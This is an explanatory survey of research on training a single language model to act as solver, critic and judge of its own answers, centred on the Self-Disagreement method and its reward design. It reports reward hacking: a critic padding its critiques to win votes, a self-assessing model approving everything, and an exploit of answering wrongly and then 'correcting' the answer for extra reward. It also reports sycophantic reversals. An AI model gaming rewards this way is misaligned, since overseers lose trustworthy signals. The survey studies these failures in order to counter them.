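# Training one network to argue against itself while it reasons

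## What it means for one network to argue against itself

A single large language model can propose a solution, write an objection to it, and then decide whether the objection holds. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models to do this. Some want models that keep a correct answer when a user disputes it. Others want a way to supervise models more capable than their supervisors.

Each method uses a single set of weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. The same weights perform every role, and a prompt, a tag or a position in the text determines which one. In the solver role, the model proposes an answer, and in the critic role, it argues against that answer. The model's decision on whether the critic was right is called the ruling.

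### Learning from scores

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and a complete response as a trajectory. Many models write at length before they answer, and this working text is called the trace, or chain of thought.

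Reinforcement learning does not need a worked solution to imitate. The training program samples several outputs for one question, scores each, subtracts a baseline from the scores, and shifts the weights so that outputs above the baseline become likelier and outputs below it less likely. An output's advantage is how far it beats the baseline. A widely used older method trains a second network to estimate that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the second network and used the average score of the group:

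$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $G$ is the number of outputs in the group, and the standard deviation in the denominator measures how spread out the rewards are.

The answer to 18 − 6 ÷ 3 is 16, because division comes first, but working from left to right gives 4. Suppose the model samples four answers, 16, 4, 4 and 12, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. With two right answers out of four, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a right answer has a larger advantage when it is rarer. If all four answers get the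 same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this happens whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

In the simplest version, every token of an output receives that output's advantage. To restrain changes to the policy, the update stops crediting a change in probability once it passes a set limit, and applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen earlier copy.

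The score in this example is a verifiable reward, which comes from a mechanical check such as comparing the final answer with a reference answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used such checks to train a model named R1-Zero, with sixteen outputs per question and a second reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The company did not use learned scoring models in this training because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without doing the intended task any better. A comparison with a reference answer is much harder to exploit, but it works only for questions with a known answer.

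### The same sum in one trace and in several contexts

In one continuous trace, the solver's working, the critic's objection and the ruling are all parts of a single output. Given 18 − 6 ÷ 3, the model might subtract 6 from 18 to get 12, then divide by 3 to get 4. It might then object that division goes before subtraction, so 6 ÷ 3 is 2 and the result should be 16. Finally, it accepts the correction and gives 16 as the answer. The model writes the objection with all of the solver's working in context, including false starts, and writes the ruling with both in context. If 16 earns the reward, the whole output shares one advantage, so training strengthens the mistaken opening along with the objection that corrected it.

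R1-Zero produced passages like this without instructions to criticise itself. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and restarted the derivation. Researchers can also request the roles explicitly. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) gives a prompt for an internal debate between labelled voices, such as a curious one and a sceptical one, within a single block of reasoning.

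In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to invent named characters who talk a problem through, and rewarded it only when its final answer matched the reference. On single questions in mathematics and science, the dialogue model was slightly less accurate than the model it was trained from, at 86.9 against 88.1 percent. When the prompt contained ten questions, it was more accurate, at 78.6 against 75.1 percent. The gain may come more from keeping the questions separate than from argument, since the model sets a new scene with new characters for each question, and the characters talk until they agree.

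With linked contexts, the model writes several separate outputs and a program carries text from one to the next. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, describe a design of this kind, which they call Self-Disagreement. The solver gets the question alone. Its written solution then goes into a fresh context, along with the question and an instruction to dispute the solution even where it appears correct. The critic never sees the reference answer. Finally the program hands the critique back to the answering role, attributing it to "one other agent", and the model must state whether the critic's final answer is correct before it commits to its own. In symbols, the probability of a whole exchange is

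$$\pi(T, A, S \mid q) = \pi(T \mid q)\;\pi(A \mid q, T)\;\pi(S \mid q, T, A)$$

where $q$ is the question, $T$ the first answer, $A$ the objection, and $S$ the ruling with the final answer. The same policy $\pi$ appears three times on the right, and only the material after each bar changes. A solver that wrote 16 may now meet an argument for 4, and ought to hold its position. A solver that wrote 4 may meet an argument for 16, and ought to give way.

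Separate contexts also let the program withhold text from each role, which one continuous trace does not allow. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the solver and the critic a private trace each. The critic reads the question and the solver's visible solution, but none of the thinking behind it. A judge, which is a separate model or person whose verdict sets the reward, reads the question, the solution and the critique, but neither private trace.

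In the strict sense, "one trace" means one unbroken output in which the roles follow each other. In the loose sense, it covers a chain of outputs from the same weights that are trained as one unit, as when Abbasloo and Cheng score the first answer and the ruling together. Most systems with a trained exchange between solver and critic produce one trace only in the loose sense. A finding about one kind need not apply to the other, because a critic in a continuous trace is extending its own earlier text, while a critic in a fresh context receives the solution as input.

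### Who is trained and who is paid

Methods with the same roles can still reward them very differently. Abbasloo and Cheng give 1 point for a correct first answer, 0.4 for a correct ruling and 1 for a correct final answer. They double the reward for the final answer when the solver and critic were both wrong. They deduct 0.5 when the model abandons a correct answer, or when its first answer is wrong and its final answer is still wrong despite a correct objection.

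On the running sum, a model that writes 16, rejects an argument for 4 and keeps 16 gets a reward of 2.4. A model that writes 4, accepts an argument for 16 and changes its answer gets 1.4. If it writes 16 but accepts the argument for 4 and switches, it gets 0.5, and if it writes 4 and rejects the argument for 16, it gets −0.5. If these four exchanges form one group, their advantages are about +1.35, +0.42, −0.42 and −1.35, so training encourages the model to keep a correct answer and to change a wrong one. Because rulings are also rewarded, the model can still learn from a group in which every final answer is wrong, provided the rulings differ in quality.

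The critic receives no reward in this scheme, and training never uses its text as a target. Abbasloo and Cheng chose this so that the critic could not learn to soften its challenges to increase its reward. Its behaviour still changes, because training the other role alters the weights they share.

Kenton and colleagues reward the critic as well as the solver. Their judge, a frozen model weaker than the policy, votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The reward is constant-sum, meaning one role gains exactly what the other loses. Outputs from both roles update the shared weights, so this is self-play, in which a model trains against itself or a copy of itself. *SPIRAL* (2025) applies self-play to two-player games, with one policy on both sides and a separate baseline for each role.

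The model being trained can also supply the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) breaks an instruction into a checklist and has the model judge whether its own response meets each item. The reward is the share of items it judges as met. The judging role is more an examiner than an opponent, but it runs on the same weights as the role it examines.

| Method | Layout | Text that training updates | What earns reward | Source of the reward |
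|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | One continuous trace | The whole output | Correct answer and format | Mechanical check |
| Shu and colleagues | One continuous trace | The whole dialogue | Correct final answer | Mechanical check |
| Abbasloo and Cheng | Linked contexts | First answer, ruling and final answer | Each of those three | Mechanical check |
| Kenton and colleagues | Linked contexts | Solver and critic | Votes won | Outside judge |
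| Dash and colleagues | Linked contexts | Response and self-assessment | Checklist items approved | The model itself |

What can go wrong depends mostly on the last column. Mechanical checks are dependable but need a reference answer or a test. An outside judge can score more kinds of task, but a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early runs without a word limit, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question. A model that scores itself needs neither an answer key nor a judge, but it can raise its score by lowering its standards.

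### Two neighbouring practices

Debate between networks with separate weights, sometimes with a third network deciding, differs from one network arguing against itself, although the transcripts can look identical. With separate weights, training the critic does not change the solver, and the two may have different blind spots. Debate between copies of one model also differs if it happens only when someone uses them, with no training on the outcome, because the exchange does not change the weights.

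Self-Disagreement almost reverses that last arrangement. After training, the model answers in a single pass with no critic running. The training changes how the model responds when somebody disagrees with it.

Prompting a model to check its work is simpler still, but it appears to do little. Abbasloo and Cheng had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, review their answers once, and measured how often each settled on the right answer after a challenge, averaged over nine benchmarks. The rate went from 50.0 to 50.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and fell from 19.9 to 18.2 percent for Gemma-2 9B. The review left the answer unchanged in 95 percent of cases. This tested only a single review by small models, and larger models may benefit more. The result does show that asking for self-criticism and training on it are separate interventions.

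### When the roles stop being different

Role collapse is the loss of any useful difference between the roles. If the critic agrees with every solution, an answer of 4 goes through as easily as an answer of 16, and the exchange is a single pass with extra text. Abbasloo and Cheng call this trivial agreement and regard it as the characteristic failure of designs like theirs. Constant objection can be just as uninformative. They instruct their critic to object every time, so only the content of its objections can help distinguish one answer from another. If it made the same complaint about 4 and 16, the complaint would provide no basis for the ruling.

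Collusion is role collapse in which both roles score higher by agreeing than by doing better work. Suppose a user asks for a reply in French, under fifty words long and without exclamation marks, and the response meets only one of these three requirements. A strict self-assessment gives it a reward of one third, while a self-assessment that approves everything gives it the full reward of 1 without improving the response. Collusion doesn't require intent, because training strengthens whatever raises the score.

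Dash and colleagues observed this when they trained both roles on the model's own verdicts without safeguards. Measured reward improved while accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test scored by fixed rules, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent by step 400. A constant-sum reward removes this particular way of raising reward, because the solver and the critic cannot both gain by agreeing.

### Four views

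Abbasloo and Cheng hold that a model can provide its own opposition, and that rewarding it for sound rulings teaches a skill that training on answers alone does not. A second view is that models develop internal argument without being trained for it. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicting perspectives within single continuous reasoning traces, and finds that this behaviour increases when training rewards only accuracy and format. A third view is that a network checking its own work will tend to approve the mistakes it was likely to make, because the same weights produce both the work and the check. A fourth view, which dates back to a 2018 proposal for training AI systems by debate, is that the roles can share weights as long as they have opposed rewards and an outside judge decides between them. Kenton and colleagues provide recent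 evidence for this view.

These views disagree on whether a single set of weights can keep a solver and a critic usefully different when every update for one role also alters the other. They also disagree on whether rewarding separate parts of the reasoning, such as the objection or the ruling, improves those parts or only increases the reward they receive.

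## The case for training a model on its own objections

Benchmarks score a single answer to each question, but in ordinary use people and other programs dispute answers, and a model may then drop one that was right. To measure how often this happens, Abbasloo and Cheng had eleven frontier models argue against Qwen3-8B. It gave up 17 to 61 percent of its correct answers, depending on the opponent. Gemma-2 9B gave up 25 to 83 percent. Three other models read 121 of these reversals without knowing which answer was right, and found genuine reasoning in none of them. The model had either conceded outright or repeated the objection as its own view.

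When Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B only on whether a single answer was right, its accuracy rose from 67.6 to 71.4 percent, but the share of correct answers it abandoned when challenged also rose, from 31.8 to 38.9 percent. Individual checkpoints fluctuate, so the endpoints may overstate this second increase, but it was still 4.4 points in a comparison across thirty checkpoints.

They conclude that knowing when to hold a position and when to give way is a separate skill, which a model has to practise against real opposition. A second model could supply that opposition, but its strength would be hard to set. If it is too weak, the policy can dismiss every objection without reading it, and if it is too strong, the best response is to agree with everything. The policy also changes during training, so a good match at the start may be a poor one later. A critic that runs on the policy's current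 weights changes with it, and nobody has to choose or run another model. The argument assumes that a model can be induced to argue against a position it has just taken.

### One training step

Self-Disagreement uses linked contexts. Before training, the model answers each of 2,629 questions 32 times. The questions come from eight datasets covering mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. Abbasloo and Cheng keep only the 476 questions that the model gets right more than 5 percent and at most 60 percent of the time. The first answer to an easy question is nearly always right, so the model could do well by rejecting every objection. When a question is far too hard, the model has no correct answer to defend and little chance of reaching one.

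For each remaining question, the program runs the exchange of answer, objection, ruling and final answer eight times. These eight runs form the group that sets the baseline. The critic disputes the first answer's strategy, decisions and reasoning, then gives its own final answer. The ruling labels that answer "correct" or "incorrect".

A language model writes from left to right, so the ruling is in the context when the model writes its final answer. The program then compares the solver's first answer, the critic's answer and the final answer with the reference. A ruling counts as right if its label agrees with whether the critic's answer matched the reference. One answer key can therefore score judgements about arguments as well as answers, and the method needs no human labels or learned scoring model.

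The critic receives no reward, so it has no incentive to be lenient with the solver. It also has no access to the correct answers. If it objected only to wrong answers, any objection would reveal that the answer was wrong, and the solver would never need to examine the argument.

### What each exchange earns

The total reward for an exchange, which Abbasloo and Cheng call the return, is

$$R = \beta\,c_S + 0.4\,c_v + c_T - 0.5\,\text{cap} - 0.5\,\text{stub}$$

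Here $c_T$, $c_v$ and $c_S$ equal 1 if the first answer, the ruling and the final answer, respectively, are right, and 0 otherwise. The multiplier $\beta$ is 2 when the solver's first answer and the critic's answer are both wrong, and 1 otherwise. The term "cap" (capitulation) equals 1 when the first answer is right but the final answer is wrong. The term "stub" (stubbornness) equals 1 when the first answer is wrong and the final answer is still wrong after a correct objection. If the program cannot read the first answer or the ruling, it replaces the whole return with −0.75. This is lower than the return from any readable exchange, so the model gains nothing by avoiding the ruling.

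| First answer | Critic's answer | Ruling | Final answer | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0.4 |

The return is 1.9 lower when the model surrenders a right answer than when it keeps it (0.5 against 2.4), and also 1.9 lower when it refuses a valid objection than when it accepts it (−0.5 against 1.4). The return itself therefore creates no bias toward holding over yielding. If training does bias a model toward one of them, a likely reason is that it is the right move more often.

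The reward in the fifth row could be exploited. A model that knows the answer could write a wrong one first, wait for a wrong objection, and then "correct" itself for the same 2.4 that an honest exchange earns. Abbasloo and Cheng say they have seen this happen in their own code. With the weights above, the trick earns at most as much as an honest answer that survives the challenge, and only 1.4 if the critic is right. But a model that often gives up correct answers has more to gain from the trick, because an honest first answer might earn it only 0.5.

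They report three controls. At matched points in training, first answers were no less accurate in the runs with an exchange. Unreadable answers stayed below 2 percent in nearly all runs, so malformed output was not a source of reward. The final answer reproduced the critic's 69.3 percent of the time when only the first answer earned a reward, and between 39.3 and 41.9 percent of the time when rulings earned one. This last check shows that the gains did not come from adopting the critic's answer. They acknowledge that a model that refused every objection would pass it too.

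Another of their runs tested the exploit more directly. A right first answer was worth only 0.5, and the model earned an extra 0.3 for correcting itself. A delayed correct answer could therefore earn 2.7, against 1.9 for an honest one. First-answer accuracy was still 70.6 percent, compared with 71.0 percent under the standard return. This was one run of 150 steps, so it does not rule out the exploit in longer training or in a more capable model.

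### What training changed

The main test of behaviour under challenge uses 17 challengers and 327 questions that were not used in training. Fifteen of the challengers are other models, ranging from a small open one to frontier systems. The other two are a frozen copy of the starting model and the model under test. Each model answers every question once, and the program shows that answer to every challenger. Abbasloo and Cheng also ran nine public benchmarks, on which each model faced objections from its own critic.

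They trained several alternatives on the same questions. One earned reward only for a single correct answer. Another reviewed its answer without an opposing argument. A third judged its own answer before answering again. They also included SCoRe, an earlier method for training self-correction. The table gives average percent accuracy on the nine benchmarks before and after the challenge.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, first answer | Qwen3-8B, final answer | Gemma-2 9B, first answer | Gemma-2 9B, final answer |
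|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Single answer | 54.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| Second look | 54.2 | 50.8 | 36.9 | 28.5 |
| Ruling on own answer | 54.9 | 52.4 | 37.1 | 29.3 |
| SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 31.5 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 | 36.9 | 37.8 |

Self-Disagreement raised Qwen3-8B's final accuracy from 50.0 to 55.9 percent. Better first answers account for 2.3 points of that gain. The other 3.6 come from a change in how the model responds to the challenge, which lowered accuracy by 3.3 points before training and raised it by 0.3 after. The trained model therefore benefits very little from arguing with itself while answering. Training mostly made it less likely to abandon right answers when challenged. A user who never disputes its answers would see almost no difference between this model and the one trained with SCoRe.

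Spending more computation on the untrained model did not produce the same result, since taking the most common of 64 final answers brought Qwen3-8B to 52.2 percent. The full method also worked on four other models. Final accuracy rose from 53.0 to 68.1 percent on Gemma 3 12B and from 71.1 to 73.4 percent on Qwen3-14B. Abbasloo and Cheng had predicted a small gain for Qwen3-14B because it rarely abandoned correct answers even before training.

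Both models resisted challenges better after training, even when the critic was a frozen copy of the starting model, which training cannot weaken. Against the frozen copy, Qwen3-8B's final accuracy rose from 60.5 to 73.2 percent, and Gemma-2 9B's rose from 30.9 to 57.7 percent. A weaker critic therefore cannot explain these gains, as it could if each model had faced only the critic that shares its weights.

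### What the objection contributes

To test whether an objection's content matters, Abbasloo and Cheng replaced the objection with one fixed passage. It described the solution as lacking rigour and possibly containing "a subtle oversight", but identified no error and gave no answer. Training against this passage raised Qwen3-8B's benchmark average by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method. Practice at being contradicted therefore seems to account for a third to a half of the gain. But the fixed passage is never right, so "incorrect" is always the right ruling and the penalty for stubbornness never applies. The rest of the gain could come from the content of the objections or from cases in which the model should change its mind.

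In another run, the objections came from Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family. The gain was 5.1 points, close enough to 5.9 that the confidence intervals overlap. This supports the claim that the method needs no second model. It gives much less support to the claim that an opponent of matching strength is better, because one of a different strength did about as well. Abbasloo and Cheng tried only one outside model, and a much weaker or much stronger one might have caused the problems they predict.

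They also recorded what the critic did over 256,000 training exchanges. When the first answer was right, the critic reached a right answer 43 percent of the time, criticising the reasoning but ending on the same answer. When the first answer was wrong, the critic was right 38 percent of the time. The policy therefore met many objections it should have accepted and many it should have rejected. In a separate check, the panel of three models judged 67 percent of the critic's objections substantive, a standard that excluded general doubt and objections that ended on the solver's own answer. By this measure, a third of the exchanges contained no real opposition, although the critic had been instructed to object.

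The trained model's rulings were at least informative in aggregate. It called the critic's answer correct on 41.8 percent of training questions, and the critic was right on 39.5 percent. On held-out questions, the figures were 62.0 and 60.4 percent. A model rewarded only for its first answer was off by 24 and 17 percentage points, respectively. Individual rulings could still be wrong, but a fixed tendency to agree or disagree could not have matched both rates.

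Changing the reward while keeping the exchange the same had a large effect on final accuracy on the 327 questions. Rewarding only the first answer produced 60.6 percent, giving 1 point each for the first and final answers produced 68.2 percent, and the full return, which adds a bonus and penalties, produced 72.2 percent. Without the ruling, the full return produced only 59.9 percent, worse than giving 1 point per answer. These are single training runs, so some of the differences may be noise, but the penalties for capitulation and stubbornness appear to work only if the model also has to rule on the objection.

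### Did the model only become stubborn?

After training, Qwen3-8B kept a right answer against a wrong objection 88.9 percent of the time, up from 53.3 percent. But it accepted a right objection to a wrong answer only 53.3 percent of the time, down from 84.1 percent. For Gemma-2 9B, the first rate rose from 25.1 to 89.5 percent and the second fell from 93.2 to 55.4 percent. A sceptic could argue that training simply made both models less likely to change their answers, whether or not the objection was right.

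The effect on final accuracy depends on how often each situation comes up. On the probe, the trained Qwen3-8B was right and its challenger wrong in 41.2 percent of cases, and the reverse was true in only 13.0 percent. Holding on to right answers more often therefore added about 14.7 points to final accuracy (41.2 percent of 35.6), while yielding less often when wrong took away about 4.0 (13.0 percent of 30.8). If the two situations were equally common, the net benefit would be much smaller.

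The trained Qwen3-8B gave a right first answer 72.9 percent of the time, so it would have scored 72.9 percent by ignoring every objection. It scored 75.8 percent, so responding to objections added about 3 points. The untrained model scored 63.5 percent and would have scored 68.2 percent by ignoring every objection. Most of the improvement on Qwen3-8B could therefore have come from getting slightly more first answers right and sticking to them. The case for training is stronger for Gemma-2 9B, which scored 67.4 percent after training, about 9 points more than it would have by ignoring objections.

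Abbasloo and Cheng base their reply on an odds ratio. In cases where exactly one side was right, the trained Qwen3-8B kept its answer 88.9 percent of the time when it should have (odds of about 8 to 1) and 46.7 percent of the time when it should have changed it (odds of about 0.88 to 1). The ratio of these odds is 9.1, compared with 6.0 for the untrained model. A model that ignored objections would have the same odds in both situations, and so a ratio of 1. On Gemma-2 9B, training raised the ratio from 4.6 to 10.6.

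This comparison is imperfect because each model defended its own first answers and so faced a different mix of cases. Abbasloo and Cheng therefore repeated it, giving every model the untrained model's first answers and the same objections to them. They averaged how often a model held its answer when it was right and how often it yielded when it was wrong, so that a gain on one rate would be cancelled by an equal loss on the other. The average rose from 68.7 to 73.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 59.0 to 76.2 percent for Gemma-2 9B.

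The researchers also tried to make the untrained models change their answers less often. Telling Qwen3-8B to keep its first answer unless the objection proved it wrong beyond doubt raised the rate at which it did so only from 53.4 to 59.5 percent. A stronger intervention directly raised the probability of the first answer until the untrained model switched as rarely as the trained one. With objections from two outside models, its final accuracy on the nine benchmarks was still lower than the trained model's, by 8.3 and 12.4 points for Qwen3-8B and by 4.4 and 7.5 points for Gemma-2 9B. For Qwen3-8B, matching the trained model's switching rate required stronger adjustments than the researchers had planned.

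An earlier method, persuasion-balanced training, simply shifted Llama-3.1-8B towards holding. The released model held 15.1 points more often than the original and yielded 14.7 points less often, so the average of the two rates barely moved. A Self-Disagreement model with the same starting point raised that average by 5.9 points. The two models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

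These results show that the model learned more than stubbornness, but not how much willingness to change its mind it had to lose. In the matched exchanges, the trained Qwen3-8B refused about 42 percent of the objections it should have accepted, while the untrained model refused 16 percent. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2, correct yielding recovered by 6.5 points and correct holding fell by 5.3, with no clear change in the average. The penalty let them trade one error against the other, but it did not reduce both.

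Rewarding the ruling had a similar effect. A version that required a ruling but did not reward it held 83.2 percent of the time and yielded 65.9 percent. With the reward, the figures were 89.4 and 58.3 percent. The average was no higher, but the odds ratio was, because it gives more weight to improvements near 100 percent. Whether the reward helped on these exchanges therefore depends on the measure. In the ordinary test against the model's own critic, the reward reduced capitulation from 2.9 to 1.0 percent of all questions and raised final accuracy from 70.5 to 73.5 percent.

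Holding to an answer is also a poor default when the opponent knows more. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest challengers, Gemma-2 9B scored 72.3 percent after training, down from 76.3 percent before. It would have scored 2.3 points higher by copying its opponent's answers.

Other research suggests that this trade-off is common. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to resist unsupported doubt from a user, to accept good evidence, or to do both. On a fact-checking dataset, training for resistance alone cut Llama-3.1-8B's unsupported reversals by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the model's rate of correcting wrong answers when given good evidence by about 50 points. Training for both goals at once helped, but on three of four datasets it still didn't improve both in Qwen3-8B.

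The same link appears in frontier models without special training. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers, half of which were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of suggestions from a user and 27 percent of those from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic, but it was also much less willing to accept a warranted correction. Self-Disagreement does better than simply trading one error for the other, but it still faces the trade-off.

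Limits on reasoning length may be part of the problem. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) concludes that caving in and self-correction rise and fall together only when a model cannot finish its reasoning. Abbasloo and Cheng capped replies at 4,096 tokens in training. Testing their models with a higher limit might show whether unfinished reasoning causes some of the refused corrections.

### Limits of the result

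The exchange rarely produced a right answer that neither side already had. When the first answer and the objection were both wrong, the trained Qwen3-8B ended on a right answer 4.3 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent before training. On Gemma-2 9B the rate fell from 10.1 percent before training to 3.8 percent after, although the two figures cover different sets of questions. The doubled reward, which also makes the exploit possible, is meant to encourage this kind of recovery, but on this evidence it achieved little.

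Even where one side was right, most of the possible improvement remains. Abbasloo and Cheng estimate that better decisions under challenge added 11.1 points to Qwen3-8B's accuracy and 14.8 to Gemma-2 9B's. Perfect decisions would have added 35.2 and 47.4 points, respectively.

The gains lasted through repeated challenges. After three rounds with its own critic, the trained Qwen3-8B answered 72.0 percent of questions correctly, and it was right in every round on 70.0 percent. The best alternative was right in every round on 53.9 percent. The trained Gemma-2 9B fell from 57.1 percent after one round to 52.4 percent after three, but stayed well ahead of the other versions.

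All of this evidence concerns questions with a known answer. The challenges also used the same wording as in training, which attributed them to another agent and then asked the model for a ruling. The results are therefore better evidence about worked arguments between agents than about users who merely express doubt or disputes without a known answer.

### Training on conflicting answers

A model's ordinary attempts at a problem can also supply opposing answers. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample eight answers to a mathematics problem and discard the problem if all eight are right or all are wrong. They then pick two answers, either at random or by taking one with the most common result and one with the second most common. For 18 − 6 ÷ 3, the pair might be a solution that reaches 16 and one that reaches 4.

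The program presents one solution as the model's own previous answer and the other as another agent's. It then prompts the model to list the points of conflict, identify the faulty steps, and either switch or defend its answer. The model writes several responses, usually eight. Like the original attempts, each response scores +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training uses both the original attempts and these responses.

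Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning links two contexts but has no separate critic to write objections. In the second response, the model writes its criticism and final answer as one continuous output, and both share that output's advantage. The method gives no separate reward for a ruling and no special penalty for capitulation or stubbornness. The opposing solution is also a sincere attempt at the problem, whereas the critic in Self-Disagreement has to attack an answer even when it looks correct.

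Liu and colleagues use a simple model of belief to explain why this training should help. Suppose several copies of a model exchange answers, and each copy treats the others' answers as evidence. If the copies are on average equally likely to be right, the exchange alone does not change the expected belief in the correct answer. That belief rises only if a copy's own criticism favours the truth:

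$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1} + \frac{\delta_{t-1}}{S_{t-1} + C}$$

Here $p$ is a copy's belief in the correct answer at each round, $S$ is the weight of the evidence it has accumulated, and $C$ is the weight that the new round adds. $\delta$ measures how much more the copy's private criticism supports the correct answer than its existing belief would predict. Talking does not change $p$ on average when $\delta$ is zero, but if $\delta$ is positive, each round raises $p$ on average, by less and less as $S$ grows. The formula does not show that training makes $\delta$ positive, which has to be tested by experiment.

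The experiments compared the method with a baseline that used the same reinforcement learning without the second stage. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics benchmarks, first for the baseline and then for training on the two most common answers.

| Model | Single answer | Vote of five copies | Five copies after one round of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8 → 32.3 | 32.8 → 34.1 | 33.6 → 35.8 |
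| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.1 → 52.4 | 52.8 → 54.2 | 52.9 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 52.7 → 56.3 | 54.2 → 56.7 | 53.6 → 61.6 |

For the baseline version of Qwen3-8B-Base, debate was slightly less accurate than a simple vote. After self-debate training, debate was 4.9 points more accurate than the vote. The trained models received more updates than the baseline, so Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for only 125 steps, compared with the baseline's 200. This model still scored 55.8 percent after debate, compared with the baseline's 52.9, but its vote before debate was a point below the baseline's. Shorter training therefore preserved the benefit to debate better than the benefit to unaided answers.

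Liu and colleagues also counted changes of mind in Qwen3-4B-Base. Changes from right to wrong fell from 3.3 to 2.2 percent of answers, and changes from wrong to right rose from 5.3 to 9.4 percent. This training appears to have improved both, unlike Self-Disagreement, but the measurements differ too much for a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues counted changes among cooperating copies of a model and did not separate cases where another copy offered a right answer from cases where none did. Abbasloo and Cheng measured responses to an opponent and sorted them by which side was right.

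Debate sometimes lowered scores even after the training. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, the trained Qwen3-4B-Base scored 87.0 percent by voting and 85.9 percent after debate. Wrong first-round answers averaged 7,121 tokens, compared with 2,227 for right ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that long, mistaken arguments dominated the shared context. Outside mathematics, the trained models had higher average accuracy than the baseline across four tests of knowledge, common sense and preferences. Debate raised that average by at most half a point over voting, although the gain reached 2 points on one test. On news summaries, a round of debate lowered the scores of both trained and baseline models.

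Neither method rewards a critic for improving on the solver. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does, but it gives each solver and critic its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The critics read the solvers' answers and write new ones. A critic's advantage is its reward minus a baseline set by the solvers' average accuracy on that question, so it is largest when the critic is right and the solvers were wrong. With three solvers and three critics, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.9 to 41.9 percent.

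## Argument that appears without being trained, and whether it decides the answer

Self-Disagreement and Self-Debate both give a model something to argue against. Kim and colleagues hold that rewarding a model for correct answers is enough to make it argue with itself within one continuous trace, and that this arguing is part of why reasoning models do well. They call such a trace a society of thought because it reads like several people questioning and correcting each other. It is fairly easy to show that such passages appear, but much harder to show that they change the answer.

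### Counting arguments

Kim and colleagues compared two reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models on 8,262 problems from six benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The models in each pair share a base model, so differences between them should come mostly from later training.

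A separate model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, counted four behaviours in every trace: asking a question and then answering it, shifting to a different idea or approach, contradicting an earlier statement ("Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling conflicting views. The table gives the percentage-point difference in the share of traces containing each behaviour. It compares answers to the same problem and adjusts for trace length, since a longer trace has more room for each behaviour.

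| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | None listed | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Kim and colleagues do not list conflict, the behaviour closest to a critic's, among the significant differences for the DeepSeek pair. R1's traces did contain 16.2 points more disagreement, antagonism or tension than V3's, but that group of labels also covers expressions of uncertainty. The evidence across the two pairs is therefore more consistent for internal questioning than for internal opposition. In R1, most of these behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

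Gemini's labels agreed reasonably well with a human reader's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.86 for conflict and 0.63 for question and answer. Kim and colleagues also asked Gemini to estimate the number of distinct voices in a trace, and tested this on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates correlated at 0.86 with the true number of speakers. It assigned words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four.

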